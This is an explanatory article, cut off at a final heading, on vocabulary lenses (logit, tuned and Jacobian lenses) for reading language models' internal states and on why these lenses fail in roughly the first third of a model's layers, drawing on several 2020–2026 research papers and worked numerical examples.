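# Why Vocabulary Lenses Cannot Read the Early Layers of Language Models

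## Reading a model's internal states as words

A vocabulary lens is a method for inspecting a language model's internal states. Between taking in a text and producing the next word, a model computes thousands of vectors, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. The lens turns one of these vectors into a ranked list of words, and researchers use such lists to follow steps of the computation that don't appear in the output. The lists usually make sense in the middle and late parts of a model, but they are mostly noise in the early part, which covers about the first third of the model that researchers have studied most closely. Researchers don't yet know whether the lens fails there or the early part holds nothing that words could name. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to use the lens to monitor a model's unspoken reasoning.

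### From text to scores

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work on lenses, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model outputs an estimate of the probability that each token comes next.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design but different learned weights. The model first uses a table to replace each token with a vector, which is 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2. Each layer then adds to the vector at each token position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

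Each layer has two kinds of block that add to the vector. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Without it, the vector at the end of a sentence could not hold any information about the beginning. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small conventional neural network, processes each position separately. If h is the vector that enters a layer and F(h) is what the two blocks compute from it, the layer outputs h + F(h).

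In ordinary use, the model applies two fixed steps only after its last layer. The final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix, W_U, then turns it into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

### The logit lens

In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tried taking them early. The resulting post, *interpreting GPT*, introduced the logit lens, named after the technical word for the scores. The recipe is to take the residual-stream vector h_l after any layer l, apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to it unchanged, and see which tokens come out on top:

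softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

A readout is the ranked list for one layer and one position. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe producing a readout as equivalent to setting the contribution of every later layer to zero.

The lens can be applied at any layer because every layer outputs a vector of the same size. In the largest GPT-2, the third layer's vector has 1,600 entries, as does the last layer's, so both can be multiplied by the same matrix. The product may still be meaningless, as a counterexample in the 2020 post shows. If each layer rotated the vector in some arbitrary way before doing anything else, and the later weights were adjusted to match, the model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, but the lens would return gibberish.

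Two features of real transformers, however, tend to keep the coordinates similar from layer to layer. Because a layer adds to its input, it can very easily learn to leave the vector unchanged, so directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. This penalty is smaller for four small changes than for one change four times as large, so the vector tends to change gradually. Neither feature guarantees that the coordinates stay the same, and they do drift with depth.

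*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives a good example of the lens at work. The model is Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, and the prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue sensibly, the model must identify the animal as a spider, a word that isn't in the prompt, and then work out how many legs a spider has. The article lists the top eight tokens at the last position for layers 15 to 30. In the lower layers of that range, the readouts include "been", "not" and "a", which are grammatical continuations with no sign of an animal. The words "spider" and "legs" appear from about layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

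Models differ in their number of layers, so depth is easier to compare as a percentage, from L0 at the input to L100 at the output. On this scale, "spider" becomes readable at about L76 and "eight" at about L85. The scale comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The paper samples 25 evenly spaced layers, so its layer numbers increase in steps of about four.

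An older example is more informative about the lowest layers. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium the capital of France as a pattern and asked for the capital of Poland. Neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" moved in the rankings through the first several layers. "Poland" ranked first at layer 18, and "Warsaw" replaced it at the end of layer 19.

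They then took the vector that the MLP block had added at layer 19 and inserted it while the model processed nonsense text. This text repeated a sequence of random words and another country's name, and was cut off just before the name would appear again. When "China" ranked first in the readout, inserting the vector moved "Beijing" to first place. Across all the countries they tried, the correct capital ranked first 21.3% of the time. That is far from reliable, but hard to explain unless the readouts had tracked something real. A readout alone is weaker evidence because, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and information the model relies on may never rank high.

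### The pattern across depth

The original post applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The readouts went through three phases, though not every position showed all three. Very early layers often gave nonsense, and the post mentions "Garland" as a typical example. The next layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech or register. Later layers gave better guesses and refined them. After "model with 175", for instance, an intermediate readout was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, while the correct word was "billion". By the middle layers, the model's eventual first choice was usually near the top of the lens's ranking.

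*Darkness Visible* (2026) measured how often the logit lens's top entry was the correct next token at different depths of a 12-layer model. Over 204,800 tokens, it was correct 3.0% of the time after the first layer, 5.0% after the fourth, 10.8% after the seventh and 39.0% after the twelfth.

The logit lens works less well on some other models than on GPT-2, however. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model of similar design, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the lens before layer 21 of 32. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, they found that the top token was often the input token. The depth at which readouts become interpretable therefore varies between models. Many researchers avoid the early layers. For example, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, used only the last ten layers, partly because early readouts can be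 poorly calibrated.

### What an unreadable layer could mean

If a concept is missing from the readout at some layer and position but the model later uses it, there are three possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The concept may be absent from the vector. In the spider example, it is certainly absent at L0, where the vector at the last position depends only on the token "has" and its place in the sequence, so no method could extract the concept from it. Attention first has to bring in information from "spins" and "webs", and something in the weights has to supply the name of the animal.

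Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, argue that early layers in general have little information from either the context or stored facts. Using a trained version of the lens on Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, they found that more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in the language, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. A predictor that has no information about the context does best by guessing common words. A lens trained to match the final output would also do best by guessing common words if the vector contained context that the lens could not extract, so the result is consistent with the context being absent but does not establish it. Gupta and colleagues ran further checks on the lens to support their interpretation.

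The concept may instead be present in another form. The logit lens assumes that the vector is already in the format that the output matrix decodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this assumption the lens's critical limitation. The 2020 post includes an example in which a text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", yet the word stayed low in the readouts at that position until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the first "plasma" to copy it.

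The readouts at that earlier position did contain a trace of the input tokens, though not within the top ten. The input tokens no longer ranked first after the first layer, but they often stayed in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, and "plasma" ranked notably high.

The third possibility is that the lens is broken at that depth. A broken lens returns much the same tokens, or random ones, whatever vector goes in, so the absence of spider-related tokens is no evidence of whether the vector represents spiders. In the second case, the lens can miss a concept in an unfamiliar form and still read other things from the same layer correctly, but a broken lens fails on everything, including content that is certainly there, such as the identity of the current token.

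All three explanations can hold in one model, for different concepts or at different depths. Researchers can tell them apart by trying better ways to read the model's internal states. If the concept is absent, no method will find it. If it is present in another form, some other method should find it, and changing what that method finds should change the model's answer. If the lens is broken, a repaired lens should produce sensible words from the same vectors.

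The spider prompt already hints at this. The J-lens, a corrected lens that first passes the vector through an average of what the later layers do, returns "spiders" at layer 21, about five layers earlier than the logit lens. But the J-lens also can't read the earliest layers, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it only starts to work at about L38. *Verbalizable Representations* leaves open whether this limit comes from the model or from the method.

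### Limits that have nothing to do with depth

Lenses also miss things for two reasons that apply at every layer, and these misses are not evidence about the early layers in particular. When a lens misses a concept because the layer is too early, the concept becomes readable at a later layer. For example, a concept that is unreadable at L20 becomes readable at L60 in the same model and on the same prompt.

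One limit comes from the vocabulary, since a lens can identify only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in material that a model processes, shows up in J-lens readouts as separate entries, "prompt" and "injection", and a human has to notice that they belong together. More abstract ideas may be scattered over many tokens and be unrecognisable at any layer.

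The other limit is that some directions in the residual stream barely affect the scores. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) measured how strongly the unembedding matrix of a small GPT-2 responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions. Ranked from strongest to weakest, the response drops to almost nothing from about the 755th direction onward. Some neurons write almost exclusively to these last directions, which lengthens the vector but has hardly any direct effect on the scores.

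In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the weakest 5% of directions, 205 in total, carry anything important. They shuffled the part of the vector along those directions between token positions in layers 20 to 23, which are past the midpoint of both models they examined most closely. The test passages contained a false fact, and they measured how often the model preferred the passage's answer to the one stored in its weights.

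In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the rate fell from 88% to 22% on one set of passages. Its performance on yes-or-no questions about cities, which came with no passage, fell only from 100% to 99%. Shuffling a control set of mid-strength directions, matched for general damage to the model's predictions, gave 81% on the passages and 83% on the city questions. The effect was much weaker in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate on the passages fell from 83% to 65%. In both models, the logit lens misses information that affects the answer, at depths where its readouts are otherwise usable.

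Even in the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 where the J-lens works, the word directions active at any one moment account for no more than 10% of the variance in the residual stream. Much of the rest appears to be syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

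## Different coordinates at different depths

During training, the unembedding matrix receives vectors only from the last layer, so it becomes suited to their format. Vectors from earlier layers may hold the same information along different directions, around a different average or on a different scale. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift. If drift were the only reason early readouts are noise, the right change of coordinates would turn them into sensible words.

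### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's vectors have two entries and its vocabulary has two words, "cat" and "dog". In the last layer, the first entry stands for "cat" and the second for "dog", so the unembedding matrix uses these entries as the two words' scores. An early layer, however, stores "cat" in the second entry and represents a cat with the vector (0, 3). If we leave out the final normalisation for simplicity, the logit lens gives "cat" a score of 0 and "dog" a score of 3, which the softmax turns into a 95% probability of "dog".

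The information is intact, and a quarter turn clockwise repairs the readout. The turn takes any vector (x, y) to (y, −x), so (0, 3) becomes (3, 0) and "cat" comes first. If the early layer stores "dog" as (−3, 0), the same turn takes it to (0, 3), which the lens correctly reads as "dog". Without the turn, the lens scores (−3, 0) as −3 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". It therefore returns "dog" for both animals, but only because the early layer uses different coordinates from the lens.

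A rotation is not always enough. Suppose the early layer also added (0, 4) to every vector. After the rotation, the cat vector would be (7, 0) and the dog vector (4, 3), and the lens would return "cat" for both. The repair would also have to subtract (4, 0) after the rotation. A matrix multiplication followed by a fixed offset, like this one, is called an affine map.

Differences in the vectors' overall length matter less, because the final normalisation removes them. But the normalisation divides every entry by the vector's length, so a single enormous entry shrinks all the others to almost nothing. Real models have a few entries that vary far more than the rest, and Belrose and colleagues found two that first appear at layer 4 of Pythia-12B.

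### How far the coordinates move

After removing those two entries, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer of Pythia-12B, which records how the remaining entries vary together. The matrices changed smoothly from layer to layer, and the further apart two layers were, the less alike their matrices were. The covariance also often changed sharply at the last layer, whose format the logit lens assumes.

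The directions of individual concepts also turn a long way across layers. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 models. To find a concept's direction at a given layer, Henry took pairs of sentences, one expressing the concept and one not, and subtracted the average vector of the second group from that of the first. Henry then picked a stretch of layers around a peak in the separation between the two groups, and compared the directions at its start and end. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation noise alone would have given 0.970. A lens that used the later direction to read the earlier vector would pick up less than a third of the concept's signal.

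Much of the change from one layer to the next is simple. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) fitted a fixed map to the change each layer makes and found that a pure rotation accounted for most of what the map could predict. The rest of the map changes lengths and angles, and these changes were three to five times as strong in the first layer as in any later one. When Belrose and colleagues deleted layers of Pythia-6.9B one at a time, deleting the first badly damaged the model's predictions, while deleting any other had almost no effect.

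Rotation also seems to be strongest in the early layers, where the logit lens works worst. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites an analysis by Fernando and Guitchounts in which early layers mainly rotated vectors, while late layers came closer to stretching them along fixed axes.

Henry estimated each layer's direction separately, so a change in direction could mean that the model moved the same content to new coordinates or that it replaced the old content with something new. A rotation could recover the concept only if the content stayed the same, so these results don't show that a rotation would make the early layers readable. Researchers can test this by fitting a correction to each layer and checking what the lens then decodes.

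### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built such a lens in 2023. The tuned lens gives every layer its own affine map, which they call a translator:

softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Here A_l is a square matrix and b_l is a fixed vector, while the normalisation and W_U are still the model's own. The logit lens sets the contribution of all later layers to zero, even if their average contribution is far from zero. The offset b_l corrects for this. The matrix A_l can undo a rotation or other change of coordinates. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) splits A_l into the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, plus a correction. If the correction and the offset are both zero, the result is the logit lens.

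Training adjusts each translator until its readouts come as close as possible to the model's own final predictions on the same text. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a final prediction p and a readout q, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v)/q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is in bits, and it is zero only if the two distributions match. This is a distillation loss, because the target is a model's prediction and not the word that really came next. Belrose and colleagues chose it so that the lens would have no incentive to learn anything about language that the model itself hadn't learned.

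They trained the translators on text held out from each model's own training set where they could get it. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, they used held-out text from the Pile, a large public collection. Each translator started as the identity and was trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total. Training all the translators for one model took less than an hour on a server with eight GPUs.

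The need for a correction was greater outside the GPT-2 family. In 2021, nostalgebraist extended the work in *interpreting GPT* to GPT-Neo and reported that keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens helped dramatically with some models. Belrose and colleagues found this only partly successful on GPT-Neo.

They also measured how far the logit lens favours some tokens over others. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average probabilities over a large body of text differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens was much less biased, and it had lower perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a predictor does on real text, at every depth of the Pythia models and of the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

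A translator trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with little loss. The loss was greater between layers whose covariance matrices differed more, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss. We would expect this if the translators were correcting for drift.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they erased one direction at a time and measured how much the readout and the model's output changed. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia-160M, they tested whether the readout and the output also changed in the same way, and found a closer match in later layers than in earlier ones.

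*Darkness Visible* shows how the gain varies with depth in its 12-layer model. The table gives the share of positions where the top entry was the correct next token.

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After layer 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| After layer 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| After layer 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| After layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

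The correction triples the accuracy after the first layer, but the tuned lens is still wrong more than nine times out of ten there.

### What the correction does in the early layers

Better predictions do not prove that a lens reads more from the layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked at where the improvement comes from in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each lens has one direction per token, and the token's score depends on how far the layer's vector extends in that direction. These directions depend on the matrix A_l but not on the offset b_l.

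From L0 to L33, the tuned lens's directions were nearly the same as the logit lens's, with an average cosine of about 0.9, so the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. Yet the two lenses almost never agreed on the top token. Nearly all of the difference came from the tuned lens's offset. When Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the two lenses gave almost identical readouts.

If A_l is the identity, and we again ignore the normalisation, the tuned lens's scores are W_U h_l + W_U b_l. These are the logit lens's scores plus an amount for each token that is the same for every text. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens does not use the input at these depths. The sum still includes h_l, but h_l contributes only the logit lens's scores, which are noise at these depths.

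A constant can still improve predictions greatly, because some tokens are much more common than others. For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three tokens and two equally common contexts. In the first context, its final prediction is 60% "the", 30% "cat" and 10% "dog". In the second, it is 60% "the", 10% "cat" and 30% "dog". At an early layer, the logit lens gives 10% "the", 10% "cat" and 80% "dog" in both contexts. The lens's average KL divergence from the final prediction is 1.43 bits.

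A suitable offset changes the readout to 60%, 20% and 20%, which is the average of the two final predictions. The divergence falls by about 95%, to 0.08 bits. But the readout is still the same in both contexts, so it contains no information about which animal is more likely.

The same thing holds for any lens that returns a fixed distribution q. If p̄ is the model's average final prediction, the lens's average loss splits into two parts:

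average KL(p‖q) = average KL(p‖p̄) + KL(p̄‖q)

The first part depends on how much the model's predictions vary with the text, and no constant can reduce it. A constant can remove the second part, which is the kind of bias that Belrose and colleagues measured. When that bias is 4 to 5 bits, as in GPT-Neo-2.7B, adding a constant can improve a lens a lot, even with no other change.

The finding is evidence against drift as the reason vocabulary lenses fail in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. If those layers held a good prediction of the next token in rotated form, undoing the rotation would lower the loss, so the tuned lens should have learned to undo it. The lens might not learn a rotation that helped only slightly if it started from the identity and training penalised large weights, as in Belrose and colleagues' recipe. The loss also rewards only information that helps predict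 the output, so an early layer could store "spider" in rotated form and decoding it might barely lower the loss.

Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the common words in early tuned-lens readouts reflect what the layers contain. In one of two checks, they found that the tuned lens's average probability for each token in Pythia-6.9B matched the final layer's, while the logit lens gave common tokens much too little probability in the early layers. But a lens that returned the average prediction for every input would also pass this check.

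Gupta and colleagues also retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. This made "the" count about as much as a far rarer token, but it was still the second most frequent top entry in the early layers. Common tokens are therefore less likely to dominate simply because the loss gives them too much influence, though the result doesn't show that the readouts depend on the text. When the researchers read the early layers with the logit lens, common tokens were a minority of the top entries, so the pattern appears only with a trained correction.

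However, they and Gurnee and colleagues studied different models, and each account could be right about the models it describes. Removing the offset in the Pythia model and checking whether the common words disappear could settle the question for that model.

The figures from *Darkness Visible* suggest that the bias-only finding doesn't hold for every model. Gupta and colleagues found that "the" makes up about 4% to 5% of tokens, so a lens that always returned "the" would do about as well as the tuned lens does before the first layer (3.5%). It would not reach the tuned lens's 9.0% after the first layer, so the readouts there probably vary usefully with the text. Even a model that had seen only the current token could achieve some of this by guessing which word usually follows it.

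### Skipping ahead to the answer

Deeper in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens does respond to the text, but it favours likely outputs over the intermediate concepts the model uses to reach them. One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts asks for the colour of a planet without naming it, so the model has to identify the planet as Mars before it can answer "red". The logit lens shows both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, though below L58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from L38 onward. At some layers "Mars" also appears, but further down the list, below likely outputs.

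Training pushes "Mars" down the tuned lens's list, even if the vector represents it clearly, because the model is about to output "red" and its final prediction gives "Mars" almost no probability. If a lens gave half of its probability to "Mars" and divided the other half in exactly the right proportions, every likely output would have half the probability it should, adding about one bit to the loss. The tuned lens can also pick up early signs that the answer will be a colour, and "red" is then a good guess whether or not the model has computed the answer yet.

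On other prompts, the same tendency produces readouts that forecast the output correctly but are useless as explanations. When the model reads a protein sequence, the tuned lens returns the next letter. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, it returns white space, although a researcher would want to know which rhyme the model has planned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the same criticism, that the tuned lens shows what a model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests on intermediate concepts, the tuned lens did worse than even the uncorrected logit lens.

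### How much drift explains

Past the early layers, a change of coordinates can make a large difference. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how readable the answers to geography questions were in Google's Gemma-2-2B. At layer 22 of 26, the tuned lens raised the score from 0.260 to 0.698. It also made answers readable at earlier layers, but a non-linear method could detect them earlier still. So some of the information was present in a form that no single affine map of this kind could turn into the right word.

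The benefit is much less certain with images. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on visual tokens, the vectors that represent parts of an image inside a language model. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points overall in one of four combinations of language model and image encoder, and did worse in the other three. In one of those three, it improved the readouts in the early layers but made them 31 to 44 points worse in layers 24 to 31.

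*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried a simpler correction on function vectors, which make a model carry out a particular task when researchers add them to the residual stream. The correction could rescale and shift each entry separately but could not rotate the vector. It made the readouts slightly worse in four of six models. The paper presents this as a stronger negative result than a failure with a more flexible lens would be. The result is good evidence that scale and offset were not the problem, but it provides little evidence about whether a rotation would have helped.

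In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full tuned lens did not learn much of a rotation either, although it allows one. Those layers therefore probably do not contain a clear forecast of the output in different coordinates. They could still contain intermediate concepts in other coordinates, which the tuned lens is not trained to find. Looking for those concepts requires a correction that is not trained to match the model's prediction, such as the J-lens.

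## The Jacobian lens and the depth at which it starts to work

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a refinement of the logit lens that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It derives its correction from what the model's later layers do to a vector. The tuned lens instead learns its correction from the model's predictions, so it favours likely outputs over the steps that lead to them. The J-lens can show intermediate concepts at depths where the logit lens returns only fragments, but it also fails in about the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

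### How a small change travels to the output

Imagine adding a tiny vector to the residual stream at layer l and position t, then letting the model carry on. The final-layer vector at position t shifts slightly. So do the final-layer vectors at later positions, because attention carries information forward from t. If the added vector is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix can describe the relationship. This matrix is the Jacobian:

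∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

Here t′ is t or any later position. The number in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final vector changes as entry j of the earlier vector changes.

In the earlier two-word example, an early layer represented a cat with (0, 3), and the readout was correct only after a quarter turn clockwise. The later layers of such a model have to make this turn before the unembedding matrix can use the vector. Their Jacobian is then the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which turns (0, 3) into (3, 0). The J-lens gets this matrix without any training and uses it to return "cat".

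The J-lens does not capture the offset, however. If the early layer also adds (0, 4) to every vector and the later layers subtract it, the Jacobian stays the same, because a constant doesn't affect rates of change. The J-lens would then return "cat" for both animals, as the rotation alone did earlier. Without an offset, though, the J-lens also can't learn to favour common words regardless of the text, which is most of what the tuned lens does in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

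### Averaging over contexts

A real model is not linear, so its Jacobian changes with the text and with the pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues average it over source positions t, target positions t′ and prompts:

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t], with t′ ≥ t

Their prompts are 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, from text that resembles a model's pretraining data. A sequence of this length has 8,256 pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t, so the average covers about 8.3 million Jacobians. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in training, makes this affordable. One backward pass gives the effect of every earlier vector on one entry of the final vector, added up over all target positions. Repeating the pass for each entry fills in the whole matrix. The result is one square matrix per layer, and the readout is

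softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J_l is the identity matrix, I. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post by a self-described beginner, checked this in code and found no difference between the two readouts when J_l was I. Because each layer adds to its input, the Jacobian between two vectors at the same position equals I plus the response of the later layers, which the logit lens omits. Few layers remain near the output, so J_l approaches I and the two lenses agree.

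Averaging across prompts separates the model's general tendency to say a word from its particular use of the concept in one prompt, which a single prompt mixes together. Suppose that in the prompt about webs and legs, a small push along the "spider" direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 and of "eight" by 1. In a story about a haunted house, the same push raises "spider" by 2 and lowers "eight" by 1. The average effect is 2 for "spider" and 0 for "eight". The average therefore keeps the word that the vector tends to make the model say across many contexts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, describes this as "what it could talk about, if asked".

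This helps to explain why the J-lens can show "Mars" on the prompt about the colour of a planet, while the tuned lens shows "red" without showing "Mars" first. The Jacobian depends on what slightly strengthening the representation of "Mars" would do in ordinary text, where it should mostly make the word "Mars" more likely. The J-lens returns "color" in the earliest layers where it works, then "Mars", then "red".

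Averaging also has a cost. If a push raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average is zero, although the direction matters every time. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this exact. They show that the average Jacobian stretches a direction v by

a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The factor a is the average size of the effect on the final layer. The factor ρ_τ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how steady the effect is across later positions. It should be high for a document's topic and low for the type of word that comes next, which keeps changing. The factor ρ_c, which also runs from 0 to 1, measures how similar the effect is across contexts. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" would lower it, because the model then has to process the same concepts differently.

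Ostrow and colleagues examined one intermediate layer in each of four open models and found that the strongest directions of the J-lens scored highest on all three factors. The formula does not include the variance that a direction explains, so the J-lens can pick out directions that account for little of the residual stream. They also warn that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it.

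The details of how the lens is computed make little difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5. By default, the lens for this model targets the penultimate layer, because including the last layer sometimes adds noise to the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the last layer mainly calibrates the next-token prediction. Their results were fairly consistent when they held the attention patterns fixed, used only the present position or only future ones, or took medians instead of means. In their tests on intermediate concepts, a J-lens computed from as few as 10 prompts beat the logit lens and the tuned lens. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models.

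### The J-space

At each layer, the J-lens gives each token a direction, which is that token's row in the matrix W_U J_l. The further a vector extends along the "spider" direction, the higher "spider" scores. Since there are more tokens than entries in the residual stream, a long enough sum of these directions could reproduce almost any vector, so describing a vector as such a sum would be very uninformative.

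Gurnee and colleagues allow only sums of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with positive coefficients. The J-space of a layer is the set of all vectors these sums can produce. To find the part of a vector that lies in the J-space, they search for the sum closest to that vector. The J-space is defined at every layer, including layers where this part is negligible.

In the layers where the lens works, the J-space part is small but strongly influences what the model reports. In one experiment, Claude thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. The word "Soccer" appears in the J-lens readout just before Claude gives it as the answer. Exchanging the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction makes Claude answer "Rugby".

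Gurnee and colleagues then repeated this with fuller representations of each concept, taken from the model's state just before it answered a request to talk about the concept. They split each representation into its J-space part, which held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They gave both parts the same strength and swapped them separately. Swapping the J-space parts brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. The model therefore relies on the directions that the J-lens finds at these depths when it answers.

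### Where the readouts become meaningful

To find the depths at which the lens works in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues first compared its directions across layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how well two layers match in the similarities among their directions, such as whether "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "Tuesday" in both. Rotating all of a layer's directions together does not change the score, so rotation alone cannot make two layers look different.

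The scores divide the model into an early block covering roughly the first third, a long middle block and a late block of a few layers. Gurnee and colleagues reason that the late block must encode the next token, and that the directions at the first layer can't mean much, because the vector there holds only the current token. That leaves the middle block as the likely place for intermediate concepts.

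The division into early and late layers does not come from using too few prompts. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted its own version of the lens to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, using 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. The broad division was visible with a single prompt, and the similarity among the early layers became clearer with more prompts.

Four other measures change at about the same depths in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

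- **Next-token accuracy** is the share of positions where the model's own first choice appears among the lens's top tokens.
- **Excess kurtosis** shows whether a few tokens stand out from the rest. It is zero if the scores follow a bell curve. If 10 tokens out of 10,000 scored ten standard deviations above an otherwise bell-shaped crowd, it would be about 7.7.
- **Persistence** is how much more often the same token ranks first at nearby positions than at positions in random order.
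- **Effective dimension** is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions that it takes to capture a given share of the variation among the J-lens directions.

| Measure | Before about L38 | About L38 to L92 | After about L92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero in most layers | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence | Near chance | Highest | Falls back towards chance |
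| Effective dimension | Small | Rises sharply at the start | Rises again |

The measures suggest that a typical early readout is close to a random ranking. In the middle layers, a few tokens stand out and tend to stay at the top from one position to the next, although they are usually not the next token. In the last few layers, the readouts predict the output. For example, when Claude concentrates on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly", "orange" ranks first in a range of layers at the token "ook". In the final layers, the top token becomes "edly", which completes the word.

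The number of J-lens directions in use at once, which Gurnee and colleagues call the occupancy, follows the same pattern. To measure it, they build up a vector from J-lens directions and count how many they can add before the next one improves the match by less than a random direction would. The occupancy is near zero through the first third of the layers and then levels off at a median of about 25.

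Before the onset, the next MLP block amplifies a J-lens direction about as much as a random one. In the middle band, it amplifies a J-lens direction roughly ten times as much as a random one, and the amplification falls in the last layers.

Gurnee and colleagues place the band between about L38 and L92, but only approximately, because they sampled just 25 layers. L33 and L38 are neighbours in the sample, so a change that takes several layers could look like a sudden jump. Only two sampled layers, L96 and L100, come after L92. Gurnee and colleagues say that the sampling makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that the transition is more gradual in some models, sometimes with smaller blocks inside the large ones. The onset layer is therefore a useful landmark in one model, but other models need not have an equally clear one.

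### Three lenses that disagree

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens in pairs. From L0 to L33, the top tokens of any two lenses almost never match, and their full readouts are far apart. The directions of the logit lens and the tuned lens are nearly the same at these depths, but those of the J-lens are almost perpendicular to both.

This happens because the early J-lens directions lie in a small subspace of the residual stream, which is also why their effective dimension is low. Suppose the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and all the J-lens directions lie in a 10-dimensional subspace. A typical logit lens direction, which can point anywhere in the 1,000 dimensions, has only about a tenth of its length in that subspace, so its cosine with any J-lens direction is at most about 0.1.

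Such a collapse also limits what a readout could reveal. In this example, the J-lens scores depend on only 10 of the vector's 1,000 dimensions. If the model represented "spider" only in the other 990, that would not affect the readout.

Between L38 and L58, the average cosine between the J-lens and logit lens directions rises from near zero to about 0.7. Their readouts still differ greatly in these layers, and the J-lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses here. From about L62, the logit lens also begins to show useful intermediate concepts, and its readouts become more like those of the J-lens. The tuned lens still tends to return the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three lenses return the model's prediction.

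### Two explanations for the early layers

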